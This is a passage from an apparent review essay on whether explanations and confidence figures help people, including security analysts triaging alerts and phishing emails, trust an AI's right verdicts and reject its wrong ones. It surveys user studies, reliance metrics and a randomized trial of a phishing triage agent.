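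After reading the explanations, the analyst still has an average trust of 80% across all 100 alerts, with 84 alerts at 86% and 16 at 50%. If explanations raise people's average trust in a detector, then either they trusted it too little before or they trust it too much now. Most of the benefit in this example comes from the 16 explanations that lowered the analyst's trust.

The starting probability matters as much as the ratio. In the queue where 9% of alerts are real, a convincing explanation with a ratio of 1.5 raises the chance of an attack to about 13%, so most alerts with convincing explanations are still false alarms. The change is also useful only if it crosses a decision threshold. Suppose the detector labels an event harmless and is right 95% of the time, and the analyst escalates anything with at least a 9.1% chance of being an attack. With the same ratios, a convincing explanation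 cuts that chance from 5% to 3.4%, so the analyst still closes the event, while an unconvincing one raises it to 17%, so the analyst escalates.

If the screen also shows a confidence figure, the 90% and 60% have to come from alerts with similar confidence. Otherwise the analyst may count the same evidence twice, once in the confidence figure and once in the list of features behind it.

*A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust* (2023) also treats people as Bayesian reasoners. In its framework, trust is appropriate when a person's estimate of the probability that the system will do what they expect equals the actual probability.

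### Why a faithful explanation may not help

The likelihood ratio depends on the reader as well as the explanation. The inventory software's scan gets the same faithful explanation as a hostile scan, so the ratio is 1 for a new analyst. A colleague who knows the software's schedule can recognise the source address and reject the alert. Only someone who knows networks would find the "time to live" explanation suspicious. A faithful explanation helps a reader catch a wrong verdict only if the reader can see that the model's reasons are bad.

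People are not especially good at adjusting their trust to the quality of an explanation. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020), participants estimated ages with a model's help, and some of them saw deliberately faulty explanations. On a 7-point question about understanding the explanations, the average answer was 5.37 for strong explanations and 4.71 for random ones. The faulty explanations did not significantly reduce trust in the model's predictions.

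*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) comes closer to measuring the ratio itself. In a question-answering game, it tested how well 57 features of AI explanations, from length to quality of reasoning, predicted whether the AI was right and whether people would choose its explanation. Grounding in evidence was among the strongest predictors of both. But the paper also reports a gap between the features that predict correctness and those that predict people's choices, and it recommends that people look for genuine understanding instead of surface familiarity.

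Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) prove in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that an explanation computed from a model's inputs and verdict adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has both. Such a reasoner knows how inputs and verdicts relate to the truth, so the explanation is not new evidence. Guo, Ustun and Hullman accept that explanations can help people with limited time and attention by making the information easier to use. An analyst with a minute per alert, for example, cannot absorb 40 network features. An explanation can also direct an analyst to information the model never had, such as the maintenance schedule.

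### Explanations that make checking easier

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation helps people make decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. Their main example is a maze in which the AI claims there is a route to the exit. Without an explanation, a person must solve the maze or trust the AI. If the AI draws the route, the person can trace it to check whether it crosses a wall.

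In Bayesian terms, such an explanation has a very high likelihood ratio. If explanations like this looked convincing for 90% of right verdicts and 1% of wrong ones, a convincing one would raise trust from 80% to 99.7%. Checking can still confirm a claim without being able to refute it, because a route that crosses a wall does not prove that the maze has no exit.

Feature attributions rarely allow this kind of check. Fok and Weld describe two ways they fail. The AI may give a credible reason for a wrong answer, so the reader notices no problem. Or it may give a bad reason for a right answer. The reader may then reject the answer, and a reader who doesn't must still solve the problem from scratch. An analyst cannot tell whether the scan was hostile from a SHAP chart that gives the number of connections 53.5 points, but might be able to from a link to the scanner's maintenance record.

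Fok and Weld therefore consider fidelity largely irrelevant to a single decision. If a language model justifies a phishing verdict by pointing out a misspelled sender address, the reader can check the address whether or not the misspelling influenced the model. Fidelity still matters to someone repairing the detector or learning where it tends to fail.

Fok and Weld's evidence is a table of 29 tasks from earlier studies. They looked for complementary performance, meaning that a person with AI help does better than either the person or the AI alone. All five tasks with explanations that allowed verification achieved it. Only three of the other 24 did, and in those three, people did as well with the AI's answers and confidence alone. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were published. A stronger test would classify the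 explanations before running the experiments.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman also dispute the claim that verification is necessary, because an explanation that correlates with the truth can be useful even if it proves nothing by itself. The 90%-against-60% explanation, for example, verifies no alert but still gives the analyst a reason to recheck 16 of them. I think they are right, though a weak correlation is easier to misjudge than a successful check.

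Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people decide whether to check an AI's answer by weighing the effort against the benefits. Suppose 20% of verdicts are wrong and acting on a wrong one wastes 60 minutes. Accepting every verdict then wastes an average of 12 minutes per alert. A check that catches every error is worth doing if it takes 3 minutes, but not if it takes 20. An explanation that shortens the check from 20 minutes to 3 should therefore reduce over-reliance.

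Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI, which was right 80% of the time, suggested an answer. When the AI was wrong, its explanation showed a route through a wall.

- Highlighting the AI's route reduced over-reliance in hard mazes (50 × 50 squares), but made no clear difference in easy or medium ones.
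- Written directions such as "left, up, right", which take effort to follow, led to more over-reliance than highlighting and did no better than giving no explanation.
- When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, over-reliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw this version.
- A bonus of $0.50 per correct maze led to less over-reliance than a bonus of $0.01.
- People put a higher money value on explanations that were easier to follow, and on explanations of harder mazes.

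These results support the cost-benefit account, but the mazes were unusually favourable to explanations because every wrong suggestion came with a visible mistake. A false alarm about a port scan can come with the same features as a real attack, and easier checking doesn't help if the check can't reveal the error.

### NIST's draft model of user trust

Bayes' theorem gives the trust a person should have. Stanton and Jensen (2021), in *Trust and Artificial Intelligence*, instead modelled the trust people do have. NIST released their draft, numbered IR 8332, for public comment in 2021. It builds trust from three formulas:

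- Trust = user's general readiness to trust AI × perceived trustworthiness of the system
- Perceived trustworthiness = user experience × perceived technical trustworthiness
- Perceived technical trustworthiness = Σ importance × (measured value ÷ risk)

The sum covers nine characteristics: accuracy, reliability, resiliency, objectivity, security, explainability, safety, accountability and privacy. The user rates the importance of each, and the ratings are rescaled to add up to 1. Risk runs from 1 to 10. The draft compares a doctor using a diagnostic system with a student using a music recommender:

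| | Doctor | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the system | 90% | 90% |
| Risk | 10 | 2 |
| Importance of accuracy | 9 ÷ 65 = 0.138 | 9 ÷ 44 = 0.205 |
| Contribution of accuracy | 0.012 | 0.092 |
| Total for all nine characteristics | 0.074 | 0.288 |

The totals are calculated from the draft's ratings, with its figure of 0.12 for 9 ÷ 65 corrected. The model sensibly gives the same accuracy less weight when more is at stake. But dividing by risk means, oddly, that even a perfect system scores only 0.1 at a risk of 10. Since the draft treats trust as a probability, the doctor would have at most a 10% chance of trusting that system.

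Stanton and Jensen call the equations illustrative and report no experiment that tests them. They leave open how to measure importance and risk, what makes a characteristic good enough, and how the main components combine. The model also has no term for whether a verdict is right. Raising explainability from 75% to 100% adds about 0.004 to the doctor's total whether the diagnosis is correct or incorrect. The model could therefore predict how much people trust a system without showing whether they trust the right verdicts. NIST withdrew the draft in January 2023 and keeps the work on its project page for historical purposes.

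### What trust questionnaires measure

The simplest way to measure trust is to ask people how much they trust a system. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) asked participants this about an AI system, and also whether they thought its information was correct. It then had them play a game in which they could send the AI some of their 100 points. The points they sent tripled, and the AI decided how many to return. The number of points sent measures trust through behaviour, but it doesn't show whether a person can recognise a wrong answer.

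*Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) notes that many trust questionnaires have not been consistently and rigorously validated, for example by developing them on one group of people and testing them on another. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures, describes a validated 12-item Trust in Automation Scale and a three-item short form. Scores on both changed when researchers made a system more or less trustworthy, and the short form predicted people's intention to rely on it. The review warns that a high or low score alone does not show that a person has good judgement.

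In the fact-checking study *Show me the evidence* (2026), people who trusted the AI more tended to use the underlying evidence less. The correlation was modest (−0.29) and does not show which caused the other.

### Measuring what people do

Behavioural measures compare people's decisions with the AI's verdicts:

- Agreement rate = final decisions that match the AI ÷ all decisions
- Switch rate = decisions changed after advice ÷ all decisions
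- Over-reliance = wrong verdicts accepted ÷ all wrong verdicts
- Under-reliance = right verdicts rejected ÷ all right verdicts
- Discrimination = share of right verdicts accepted − share of wrong verdicts accepted

Measures of agreement and switching don't account for whether the AI was right, so neither can show whether trust is calibrated. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that used objective measures of appropriate reliance. Thirteen measured over-reliance, but only eight measured under-reliance. Over-reliance alone is a poor guide, because a person who rejects every AI verdict, including the correct ones, gets the best possible score.

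An invented example shows how the measures can diverge. Suppose an AI gives 100 verdicts, of which 80 are right, to one group without explanations and another with them:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts accepted | 70% (56 of 80) | 80% (64 of 80) |
| Wrong verdicts accepted | 30% (6 of 20) | 55% (11 of 20) |

With explanations, overall acceptance rises from 62% to 75%, and a questionnaire would probably show higher trust too. But discrimination falls from 40 points to 25, and the share of accepted verdicts that are right falls from 90% to 85%. People still make more correct decisions, 73 instead of 70, because most verdicts are right and people accept more of them. Accepting every verdict would give 80 correct decisions but no discrimination.

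People can accept more of an AI's advice without clearly getting better at telling right advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), where the AI was right 75% of the time, a richer interface raised acceptance of right advice from 67.8% to 77.4% but lowered rejection of wrong advice from 43.8% to 35.4%. The gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong advice barely changed, from 11.6 points to 12.8.

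Signal detection theory, a method for studying how people tell signals from noise, separates these two effects. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies it by counting accepted right advice as a hit and accepted wrong advice as a false alarm. One number, usually d′, then measures how well people tell right advice from wrong, and another measures their general tendency to accept advice. In the invented example, d′ falls from 1.05 to 0.72, while the tendency to accept increases.

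### Reliance when the person and the AI disagree

If an analyst would have called an event an attack anyway, agreeing with the AI is not evidence of reliance. Some researchers therefore count only cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts them into four outcomes:

| First answer | AI advice | Person keeps the answer | Person switches |
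|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Incorrect self-reliance | Correct AI reliance |

Two rates summarise the table. Relative AI reliance is the share of the bottom row in which the person switches. For example, if an analyst starts out wrong on 15 alerts that the AI gets right, and switches on 9, relative AI reliance is 60%. Relative self-reliance is the share of the top row in which the person keeps their answer. "Over-reliance" is narrower here than in the maze studies, where it also included people who would have made the AI's mistake on their own, so figures from the two kinds of study are not comparable.

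Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI when they disagree. They distinguish the loss caused by following the AI too often or too rarely from the loss caused by following it in the wrong cases. Suppose an analyst and a detector disagree on ten alerts, and the detector is right on six. If the analyst follows it six times, they have relied on it the right amount, but if three of those six verdicts are wrong, only four of the ten final decisions will be right.

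Guo, Wu and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI. The original researchers had suspected that people relied on the AI too much. People did follow it somewhat too often, but this explained little of their loss in performance. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, which a general warning to trust the AI less would not fix.

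Accepting a wrong verdict can be sensible when the AI is usually right. Fok and Weld therefore prefer to judge reliance by whether the person followed the judgment, their own or the AI's, that was more likely to be right given what was known at the time.

### What a study needs

To study calibrated trust, researchers need to know which verdicts are correct and include enough wrong ones. If a detector is right 95% of the time, a participant who sees 30 alerts will see only one or two errors. Vasconcelos and colleagues used 30 easy and medium mazes with exactly six wrong suggestions. Adding errors makes it easier to measure whether people can tell correct verdicts from wrong ones, but it also reduces how much trust the AI deserves, so the acceptance rates may not carry over to a more accurate system.

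It also needs a group that sees the same verdicts and confidence figures without explanations, and a group that sees meaningless explanations is useful too. Guo, Ustun and Hullman reanalysed a study in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with an AI's help. Highlighting the words that influenced the AI's answers raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7. The AI was much better at the task than the participants, so anything that made them accept more of its answers would have improved their results. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) makes the same point about that study.

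Finally, researchers need to record each person's decision before and after the advice, as 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review did. Without the first decision, they cannot tell whether the AI changed anyone's mind. But deciding before seeing the advice may make people think harder about the case, whereas a SOC analyst usually sees the detector's verdict first. Adding a group that sees the verdict immediately would show how much the order matters.

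## Does an explanation calibrate trust better than a confidence figure alone?

Most direct comparisons of explanations with confidence figures come from outside security, from tasks such as guessing people's incomes or judging whether a review is positive. The results of the two best-known experiments, published in 2020 and 2021, both favoured the confidence figure alone, but one experiment was very small and the other found an exception.

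### Guessing incomes

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy asked people to predict whether someone in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight facts about the person, such as age, occupation and marital status, made a prediction, and then chose whether to keep it or adopt the AI's. They practised on 20 cases with feedback and then did 40 more, which the researchers drew equally from five levels of AI confidence. This sampling brought the AI's accuracy down to 75%. Participants got 65% right on their own.

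Half of the 72 participants in the first experiment were told how many times out of 10 the AI was right about similar people. The other half adopted the AI's prediction about equally often at every confidence level. Those who saw this figure adopted the prediction more often when confidence was above 80%, and seemingly less often when it was below 60%.

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced the confidence figure with a SHAP bar chart showing how far each fact had pushed the prediction up or down. Only nine people saw the chart, and the researchers compared them with nine people from the first experiment who had seen the prediction alone and nine who had also seen the confidence figure. People with the chart adopted uncertain predictions about as often as confident ones, much like the group that saw the prediction alone (p = 0.66).

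Nine people are too few to show that explanations have no effect. The test also favoured the confidence figure, because it measured whether people's choices followed the AI's confidence, and one group could see that number on the screen. The chart contained the same information in principle, since bars that nearly cancel out mean an uncertain prediction. But the researchers suspect that people without training only looked at whether the longest bars made sense. Marital status often had the longest bar, which looked sensible whether the AI was confident or not.

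Neither the confidence figure nor the explanation made people's final answers more accurate. The cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for people, who did worse than the AI at every confidence level. Someone who rightly doubted a prediction made with 55% confidence had no better answer to give. Calibrated trust therefore improves decisions only if the person knows something the AI doesn't, or can find it out.

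### Judging reviews and answering exam questions

For *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) ran a much larger study, with 1,626 people. They pointed out that eight earlier studies, including the one on fake hotel reviews, had used an AI that did better alone than with a person making the final decision. To avoid this, they chose questions on which the AI and people were about equally accurate.

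Participants judged 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as positive or negative, or answered 20 questions from a law-school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the exam questions. One group saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. Each group had about 100 people. For reviews, LIME highlighted the words that had influenced the AI. For exam questions, a researcher supplied an argument of one or two sentences.

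Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. On beer reviews, people working alone got 82% right. With the AI's answer and confidence they got 89%, and with an explanation added they got 88%.

These averages combine opposite effects. Explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right, but on beer reviews and exam questions it made them less accurate when the AI was wrong, because they accepted more of its answers, whether right or wrong. On book reviews, explanations instead improved accuracy on the AI's mistakes by 5% compared with confidence alone. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of these mistakes were obvious to people, who may have learned to rely on the AI less.

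The explanations had little room to help. The AI got 8 of the 50 reviews wrong in each set. Seven of those errors were among the 25 answers with the lowest confidence, and only one was among the 25 with the highest. Confidence alone therefore separated a group of answers that was 96% correct from one that was 72% correct. To add much, an explanation would have had to reveal which 7 of the 25 low-confidence answers were wrong.

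The researchers also tried an adaptive display, which showed reasons for the AI's answer when confidence was high and for the two most likely answers when confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often when it was uncertain, but their accuracy did not improve. On the exam questions, 63% said the AI's help was useful with adaptive explanations, compared with 45% with confidence alone, although accuracy was almost the same (p = 0.87).

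### Newer experiments on reported trust

Three experiments from 2025 and 2026 mainly measured how much people said they trusted an AI. None of the reported results show how often people accepted the AI's right and wrong verdicts.

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (explainable AI), showed 418 people in the UK an AI's assessments of 15 skin marks. Everyone saw a score for how likely the mark was to be melanoma, a score for how reliable the prediction was, and a map of the areas that had influenced the prediction. The introduction differed across five groups. One group saw no examples, and three saw confident predictions, unconfident predictions, or one of each, respectively. The fifth also learned that slightly rotating or blurring an image could greatly change the AI's answer. The researchers published their analysis plan in advance and offered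 a bonus to the 10% of participants who best estimated the AI's accuracy.

Disclosing this weakness was associated with higher trust. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who knew about it rated their trust in the predictions at 73 on average, compared with 67 for the group with no examples. The other groups fell in between. It is less clear that disclosure improved calibration, which the researchers measured as the distance between people's ratings and the AI's actual performance. The group that knew about the weakness and the group with no examples differed significantly in calibration on only three of six performance benchmarks.

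Calibration did not improve over the 15 cases either, but participants never found out the true diagnoses, so they had little to learn from. The set of cases a person saw explained about 31% of the variation in calibration, while the introduction explained about 3%. Ventura and colleagues infer that people noticed how well the AI was doing. A simpler explanation is that most of the benchmarks depend on the AI's accuracy on the set, so a person who rated every prediction at 70 would look well calibrated on one set and badly calibrated on another. The set explained only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

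This experiment had no group without the map, so it cannot show whether an explanation adds anything to a score. Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, came closer to that comparison. They asked 196 people to imagine choosing an AI system to recognise handwritten digits. One group saw only accuracy percentages. The other also saw a global explanation, which mapped where the model was certain or uncertain across the whole dataset, and individual digits as local examples. The groups' questionnaire answers did not differ significantly in trust (p = 0.93) or satisfaction (p = 0.25). Mistrust was slightly higher in the group that saw the explanations. The paper at one point calls this difference significant, but its p-value of 0.070 is above the paper's own threshold of 0.05.

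People who saw the maps trusted one model more than another with the same stated accuracy. The model they trusted more had fewer uncertain points, but the models also differed in whether the digits they marked as uncertain were badly written, so it is unclear which difference affected trust. When asked what they had relied on, 36 people said the number of uncertain points and 29 said the individual digits. Counting uncertain points is a poor strategy because a model that marks few cases as uncertain may be overconfident.

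Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested 28 clinicians, most of them radiologists. The clinicians classified breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant in five stages of ten images each. They worked first without AI, then with its diagnosis, then with its probabilities, then with the suspected tumour marked, and finally with markings that showed where the AI's confidence was higher or lower. Everyone followed the same order, so practice and fatigue may have affected the comparison between stages. The study tested the explanations' effect only on mental demand and stress. Marking the tumour raised stress by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale, and no stage significantly changed mental demand.

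Compared with no figure, a confidence figure below 90% reduced rated trust by 0.16 points and agreement by 0.19, and clinicians took longer to decide. A figure of 90% or more did not significantly change trust or agreement, although the researchers write in the abstract that high confidence substantially increased trust. Agreement is the closest measure to reliance here, because the researchers treated it as acceptance of the diagnosis, but they did not report it separately for right and wrong diagnoses.

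Rezaeian and colleagues also conclude that high confidence caused over-reliance, which reduced accuracy. They report a drop of 1.5 percentage points with high confidence (p = 0.020) and 8.7 points with low confidence (p = 0.675). These numbers are hard to believe because they imply that one estimate was about 30 times as uncertain as the other. If the two p-values were swapped by mistake, correcting them would make the uncertainties almost equal. The significant drop would then belong to the low-confidence images, which were probably harder to diagnose, and the evidence for over-reliance would disappear. If the two estimates were swapped instead, the evidence would be stronger than reported.

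### Effect sizes across many studies

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled experiments in which some people saw only an AI's prediction and others also saw an explanation. Across 7,706 participants, explanations raised accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If the standard deviation of people's accuracy were 10 percentage points, the gain would be 0.9 percentage points. People who saw both a prediction and an explanation outperformed people with no AI help by 0.52 standard deviations, so without a prediction-only group, it is easy to attribute the prediction's benefit to the explanation.

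Even the small gain may be an overestimate, because it was largest in the studies with the weakest methods:

| Risk of bias in the study | Gain from explanations (standard deviations) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 | 0.38 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| High | 0.28 | Below 0.01 |

The type of explanation (feature attribution, counterfactual or example) made no significant difference. Haag measured the accuracy of decisions, not trust or reliance, so an average near zero could hide the pattern in the beer reviews, where gains when the AI was right offset losses when it was wrong. The comparison groups saw a prediction but not necessarily a confidence figure, so explanations might do even worse against a confidence figure alone.

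*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and reported trust, which accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. The results varied much more between studies than chance would explain. Most of the studies used questionnaires, and the correlation does not show whether the extra trust went to AI systems that deserved it.

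Trusting an AI more can help people when its advice is right but hurt them when it is wrong. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a study of 224 dermatologists, those who trusted the AI more were better at switching to its right answers but worse at keeping their own right answers when it was wrong. The paper reports that trust explained 24% and 21% of the variation in the two behaviours, but its test statistics imply only about 6% and 4%, so it seems to have reported correlations without squaring them. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) found the same pattern among people who could question an AI about its explanations.

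### Why explanations add so little

Explanations may persuade people without informing them. The exam questions fit this interpretation well, because the researchers wrote arguments for wrong answers in the same tone and style as those for right ones. The quality of an argument therefore gave readers little help in judging the answer, since wrong answers were probably about as likely as right ones to come with a convincing argument (a likelihood ratio close to 1). *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that about 320 people relied on an AI's predictions more when a language model added a neutral or mildly persuasive explanation, but were no more accurate. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) reports that, in a study of 301 participants by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers without helping them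 tell right answers from wrong ones.

Persuasion does not explain all the results. In the 2026 experiment, the explanations meant to be most persuasive led people to rely on the AI less than milder ones did, perhaps because people found them unconvincing. The SHAP chart in the income experiment did not make people accept more predictions. On book reviews, explanations helped people with the AI's mistakes.

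The verification view predicts that explanations fail only when they leave the answer hard to check. That fits the income task, where a bar chart could not reveal what someone really earned, but it fits the beer reviews less well. Participants could see the whole review and took only about 17 seconds to judge one, yet highlighting still made them worse at catching mistakes. They may have read the highlighted opening and missed a negative ending. In a pilot study, this harm was smaller when the display highlighted words supporting both sides. People can therefore skip even an easy check if the explanation makes it seem unnecessary.

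Cau and Spano (2025) found that when the AI was wrong and its confidence was low, explanations reduced over-reliance among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking but increased it among people who do. This result is also hard to explain by effort alone, because people who enjoy effortful thinking should then have been the hardest to mislead.

The experiments may also have been unsuitable. Participants in the income study were not experts. Zhang and colleagues tried to give some of them an advantage by showing them marital status and hiding it from the AI, and this made no significant difference. But hiding it lowered the AI's accuracy on a standard test only from 84% to 83%, so knowing it did little to help people correct the AI's mistakes, and the experiment did not really test what happens when people have important knowledge that the AI lacks.

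People may also need a chance to learn what an explanation looks like when the AI is wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed 370 experimental conditions from 74 studies and concluded that combining explanations with feedback on outcomes is promising. But Bansal and colleagues gave feedback after every answer and still found no overall gain. Haag's low-bias studies also showed the smallest effect, so careless experiments are less likely to have hidden a large benefit. However, ratings of bias do not assess whether participants knew enough to challenge the AI.

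Persuasion best accounts for the results of the text tasks, where the display argued for one answer. The verification view better explains why the income chart had no effect. It remains unclear whether explanations help experts with independent knowledge, because the experiments with clinicians did not compare explanations with a confidence figure alone for both right and wrong verdicts. A review by Rosenbacke and colleagues, summarised in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, found that clear and clinically relevant explanations could raise clinicians' reported trust, while confusing ones could have no effect or lower it.

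### What carries over to security

A confidence figure probably helps a SOC only if it is calibrated for that SOC. Zhang and colleagues checked that their models' probabilities matched the outcomes, and Bansal and colleagues used isotonic regression to correct theirs for the review tasks. An uncalibrated figure would mislead the people who followed it most closely.

Because attacks are rare, accepting more of an AI's answers can add more mistakes than correct decisions. Suppose an explanation makes people accept an extra 5% of the answers, whether right or wrong. On 50 beer reviews, that adds about two correct decisions and 0.4 mistakes. In the earlier queue of 1,098 alerts, of which 99 are real, it catches about five more attacks but adds about 50 needless investigations. If a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the two effects cancel out. An explanation that improved accuracy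 in the laboratory could be worthless in a SOC even if people respond to it the same way.

It is also harder to learn from mistakes when they are rare. In the review and exam tasks, the AI was wrong on 16% to 35% of the questions, and participants found out immediately. In the base-rate example, only one of the 98,902 events the detector clears is an attack. An analyst could accept "harmless" verdicts for months before getting a wrong one, and might never find out that it was wrong.

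Time pressure probably makes people easier to persuade when the AI is wrong. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* argues that people who are rushed or overloaded can become anchored to the AI's account of a problem and miss its errors. Participants in the income study were under less time pressure than analysts in a SOC, since they had to wait ten seconds before submitting each prediction and had no growing queue of live alerts.

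Expertise could make explanations more useful. An analyst who knows when the inventory software runs has the kind of independent knowledge that participants in the income study lacked, and could use an explanation to find the alerts where that knowledge matters. But in the dermatology results, the experts who trusted the AI more were still worse at rejecting its wrong advice.

None of these experiments included an adversary, since neither the people in the census data nor the reviewers were trying to fool a model. If an attacker can get a malicious file classified as harmless with 99% confidence, the confidence figure, which was the most useful cue in these experiments, becomes a reason to accept the wrong verdict.

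## Do professional security analysts trust the right alerts?

Few experiments have tested whether security analysts accept an AI's correct verdicts and reject its wrong ones. The most informative one studied a Microsoft AI agent that triages emails employees have reported as suspicious. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) gave this task to 167 professional analysts and planted mistakes among the agent's verdicts.

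### How the Microsoft trial worked

Bono started with 93 emails that Microsoft employees had reported. Expert graders judged 11 of them malicious and 82 harmless. Each analyst labelled 25 emails as malicious or not, using material such as screenshots, the raw text and pictures of the pages behind the links. Bono randomly assigned the analysts to three groups:

- The control group (52 people) saw the emails in random order and heard nothing about AI.
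- The aware group (56) saw the agent's verdict on each email and could open a file containing a short rationale. Emails that the agent called malicious came first.
- The blind group (59) saw the emails in the same order as the aware group, but without verdicts or rationales, and did not know that an agent had sorted them.

The agent had classified all 93 emails correctly, so Bono had to invent errors. Each queue contained one attack that the agent appeared to clear and one harmless email that it appeared to flag. That left 4 of its 5 "malicious" verdicts (80%) and 19 of its 20 "harmless" verdicts (95%) correct, and Bono told the aware group these approximate percentages. Pay depended on speed and accuracy, and the accuracy score gave four points for each attack caught and one for each harmless email correctly labelled.

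### Gains in speed and accuracy

According to the headline result, analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many attacks per minute as the control group, and F1 rose from 0.53 to 0.93. Both figures assume that the agent makes no mistakes and that analysts review only the emails it flags, because software closes the rest, as in the product. The 6.5 also assumes that about 12% of the emails are malicious. With the planted error rates and 20% malicious emails, the ratio falls to 3.1.

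In both scenarios, Bono attributes 83% of the speed gain to skipping the cleared emails and the other 17% to what the aware group knew about the agent, including its verdicts and rationales.

The task was hard. Analysts in the control group found 79% of the attacks, but only 42% of the emails they called malicious were. Long experience did not seem to help. Analysts with less than a year in the job found 8 to 9 percentage points more of the attacks than more experienced analysts. Bono suggests this may be because junior staff do more of this work.

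### Which verdicts the analysts accepted

The aware group labelled all 25 emails, including those the product would have closed. Bono could therefore compare its decisions with those of the control group, which judged the same kinds of email without seeing a verdict:

| Agent's verdict | Analyst's label | Aware group | Control group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | Malicious | 88% | 82% | 0.367 |
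| Malicious, wrong | Malicious | 54% | 48% | 0.568 |
| Harmless, correct | Harmless | 86% | 65% | 0.009 |
| Harmless, wrong | Harmless | 46% | 17% | 0.001 |

When the agent wrongly labelled an attack "harmless", analysts who saw its verdict missed the attack 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts who did not see it. Those who saw the verdict missed 12% of attacks correctly labelled "malicious". The planted errors came from the same small set of attacks as the correct alarms, so the difference between 46% and 12% shows how much the label mattered.

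The verdicts did not make analysts better at telling correctly cleared emails from wrongly cleared ones. The control group called correctly cleared emails harmless 48 percentage points more often than wrongly cleared ones, and the aware group did so 40 points more often. The signal-detection measure of this ability, d′, was 1.34 in the control group and 1.18 in the aware group, a difference that could be due to chance. The verdicts mainly made analysts more likely to call a cleared email harmless, whether it was or not.

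Some of this deference was sensible. The aware group knew that an email the agent called "harmless" had only about a 5% chance of being an attack. On the trial's pay scale, calling an email malicious makes sense when the chance of an attack is at least 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 20%. To overrule the agent, an analyst starting from 5% would need evidence about five times as likely to appear in an attack as in a harmless email. Even an ideal reasoner would therefore miss some attacks that looked only mildly suspicious.

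The analysts also deferred more to the more accurate kind of verdict, much as people in the income experiment followed a stated confidence figure. But knowing that 95% of clearances are right does not help analysts identify which ones are wrong.

In both groups, analysts accepted the agent's verdict on flagged emails 34 percentage points more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Bono concludes that analysts were not approving the agent's alarms automatically, and their decisions support that, since they rejected nearly half of the false ones. Of 100 flagged emails, 80 would be attacks and 20 harmless. At the aware group's rates, analysts would dismiss about 9.6 of the attacks and 9.2 of the false alarms, which would do more harm than good if missing an attack is worse than acting on a false alarm.

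The combined result reflects this under-reliance. With the planted error rates, analysts who reviewed only flagged emails had an F1 of 0.77. An agent that finds 80% of attacks and is right in 80% of its alarms has an F1 of 0.80. The analysts did far better with the agent than without it, but no better than the agent alone.

### When showing the verdict does net harm

Whether a SOC should show analysts the "harmless" verdicts depends on how much worse a missed attack is than a false alarm. Suppose the agent clears 100 emails, 95 of them correctly. Compared with analysts who see no verdict, analysts who see it produce:

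- 95 × (86% − 65%) ≈ 20 fewer false alarms
- 5 × (46% − 17%) = 1.45 more missed attacks

Showing the verdict does net harm if a missed attack costs more than about 14 times as much as a false alarm (20 / 1.45). The verdict helps at the ratio of 4 used in the trial's pay scheme, and still helps slightly at the ratio of 10 in Chowdhury and Tanvir's simulation. At a ratio of 100, the extra misses cost about seven times what the avoided false alarms save.

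The break-even point rises as the agent's clearances become more reliable:

| Clearances that are correct | Fewer false alarms per 100 | More missed attacks per 100 | Break-even cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20.0 | 1.45 | 14 |
| 97.3% | 20.4 | 0.78 | 26 |
| 99% | 20.8 | 0.29 | 72 |

The middle row shows what an agent with the planted error rates would achieve if about 12% of emails were malicious, as in Bono's original sample. The table assumes that analysts defer equally in each case. They would probably defer more to an agent they knew was more accurate, which would increase both misses and avoided false alarms.

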